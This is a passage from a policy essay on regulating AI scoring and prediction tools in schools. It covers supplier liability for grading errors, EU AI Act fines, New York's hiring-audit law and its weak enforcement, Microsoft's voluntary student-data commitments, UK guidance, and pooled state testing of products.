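The examination body has to correct the students' grades, even though the supplier caused the fault, because it issued the grades and only it can change them. It should also tell any university that received the wrong ones. Re-marking 1,200 essays takes 200 hours, and the contract should let the examination body recover the cost of this work from the supplier. If the examination body had mislabelled the batch, it should bear most of the cost, but the supplier should pay part of it if its software accepted the wrong label without a warning.

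### Fines, and who can impose them

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, providers and deployers that breach their main duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, and the July 2026 amendments extend this to somewhat larger ones. A supplier with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000 for such a breach.

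Schools are less exposed to fines because each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined at all. The impact assessment required by Article 27 is also not among the duties that carry these fines, so a school that skips it faces a penalty only if national law provides one.

Which authority enforces the rules depends on who built the model. The AI Office will supervise a company that sells a grading system based on its own general-purpose model, while national authorities will supervise a company that builds on someone else's. National authorities will also supervise schools that use either product. Parents may struggle to work out where to complain, so the school should tell them in its notice to students. Fines go to public funds and don't correct any student's grade, which is another reason to require rescoring in the contract.

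### Whether audits work

Schools have little experience with compulsory AI audits, but New York City has required them for hiring tools since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer can use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has compared the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

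In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer without these documents broke the law or has no such tool. An employer whose audit went badly also has an obvious reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

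Enforcement was weak as well. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. Few rejected candidates know that a tool scored them, so an agency that relies on complaints will receive few.

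Public audits can change products. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* audit found that Microsoft's software for identifying gender from photographs was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate was 1.5%. Amazon, which the first audit had not named, had a rate of 31%. The comparison doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement. But outsiders ran the test and named the companies, neither of which happens when an employer hires its own auditor and decides whether to publish the results.

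A state could avoid New York's main mistakes fairly easily, because it knows which schools it funds. It could list the products that need an audit, rather than let buyers decide which ones do, and forbid payment for any listed product that hasn't had one. It should also inspect a random sample of schools each year. The audit also has to check whether a product does its job well. New York's law doesn't require an auditor to check whether a tool picks good employees, and an essay scorer could treat every group alike while scoring all of them badly.

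### Microsoft's commitments and the UK's standards

Companies make voluntary commitments faster than governments pass laws. In September 2026 Microsoft agreed to ten protections that the American Federation of Teachers had drawn up. They include human review of high-risk decisions and a ban on training AI models with student data, except for safety and security. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* explains that districts can add the protections to existing contracts from 1 November without renegotiating. The company released a plain-language guide for parents on 2 December.

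Only after a district adds the terms to its contract can it end the contract and seek damages if Microsoft breaks them. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* reports that about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest. It also quotes Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the city's moratorium. She calls the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they don't address how AI affects children's learning and well-being.

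*Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) points to a weakness in the privacy terms, which still let Microsoft "improve products" with data about how students and teachers use its tools, once it has removed identifying details. Research on other kinds of data shows that AI models can often identify people even after such details are removed. The protections also leave a gap for anyone buying a scoring system, because none of the ten sets a level of accuracy. In its summary, Microsoft promises to report data breaches within 72 hours, but that promise doesn't cover wrong grades.

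In its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), the children's group Fairplay hopes that the deal won't persuade lawmakers that legislation is unnecessary. Its director, Josh Golin, told Common Dreams that the deal puts an unfair burden on schools, and that attorneys general and private individuals should be able to enforce industry-wide standards. He is right that a small district is badly placed to sue Microsoft. The terms also apply only to suppliers that agree to them. Anthropic has since adopted them, but ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reported in September that Google, the dominant supplier to American schools, had not said whether it would offer anything similar.

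The UK's Department for Education relies on guidance. Under its product safety standards for generative AI, first published in January 2025 and expanded a year later, suppliers should filter harmful content, alert staff to worrying use and test new versions before release. The later version also covers emotional dependence and tools that do too much of a student's thinking. The standards are a useful free checklist, and a school can make them binding by putting them in its contract. They have no penalties or inspector of their own, and they don't cover models that predict which students will drop out, because those models aren't generative.

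*Teaching to the Tech*, from the think tank American Compass, proposes compulsory certification, under which companies would have to meet federal guidelines before selling AI products to districts that pay with federal funds. This would cover suppliers that refuse voluntary agreements, and districts would not each have to negotiate alone. But a certificate should lapse when the provider changes the model, unless the new version passes the same tests.

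American state laws don't yet cover AI scoring and prediction adequately. Education Week (2026) counted at least seven states with a comprehensive policy on AI in schools by August. The Florida Department of Education's rule, *Internet Safety Policy*, requires districts to adopt policies on AI teaching tools by July 2027, but it excludes systems that analyse, classify or predict. The model bill in ExcelinEd's *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026) likewise defines its generative tools as ones that teach students directly and leaves out monitoring systems. For now, a district that buys an early-warning or exam-monitoring system has to rely mostly on its own purchasing conditions.

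### Small districts, small suppliers and shared testing

All this checking is a lot of work for a district with one technology officer. The USC Center for Generative AI and Society advises districts to demand evidence of pilot testing and outside validation. This is good advice, but following it requires someone who can tell a sound validation study from marketing material.

Suppose 150 districts want the same essay scorer and a thorough test takes 200 hours. Testing it separately in each district would take 30,000 hours. If the state spent 400 hours on a better test and each district spent ten on a local check, the total would be 1,900. The state could also pool enough essays to measure errors for groups with very few students in any one district.

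Suppliers would save time too. If each of the 150 districts sent its own questionnaire and each took 20 hours to answer, a supplier would spend 3,000 hours, nearly two full-time jobs for a year. A large company can absorb that, but one with ten employees may stop selling to schools. The EU tries to help smaller providers by giving them a simplified form for their technical documentation. This seems better than lowering accuracy requirements, because a wrong score harms a student just as much whatever the size of the company behind it.

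The Federation of American Scientists proposes an optional state list of approved products. Districts could still buy unlisted products, but would have to do the full review themselves. The state could revoke approval, and would help small suppliers prepare their applications. Most small districts would probably buy only from the list, so a new supplier's survival could depend on how quickly the state reviewed its application. A deadline for decisions would reduce that risk.

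When districts share testing, one mistake can also affect many of them. Massachusetts used one contractor for the whole state, and a single fault affected 145 districts. A teacher in one of them discovered it, so the ten-hour local check is worth keeping even when the state has done its work well.

The state should choose the tester and charge suppliers a fee based on their size. A tester hired directly by the supplier has a reason to be lenient, because its next contract may depend on the result.
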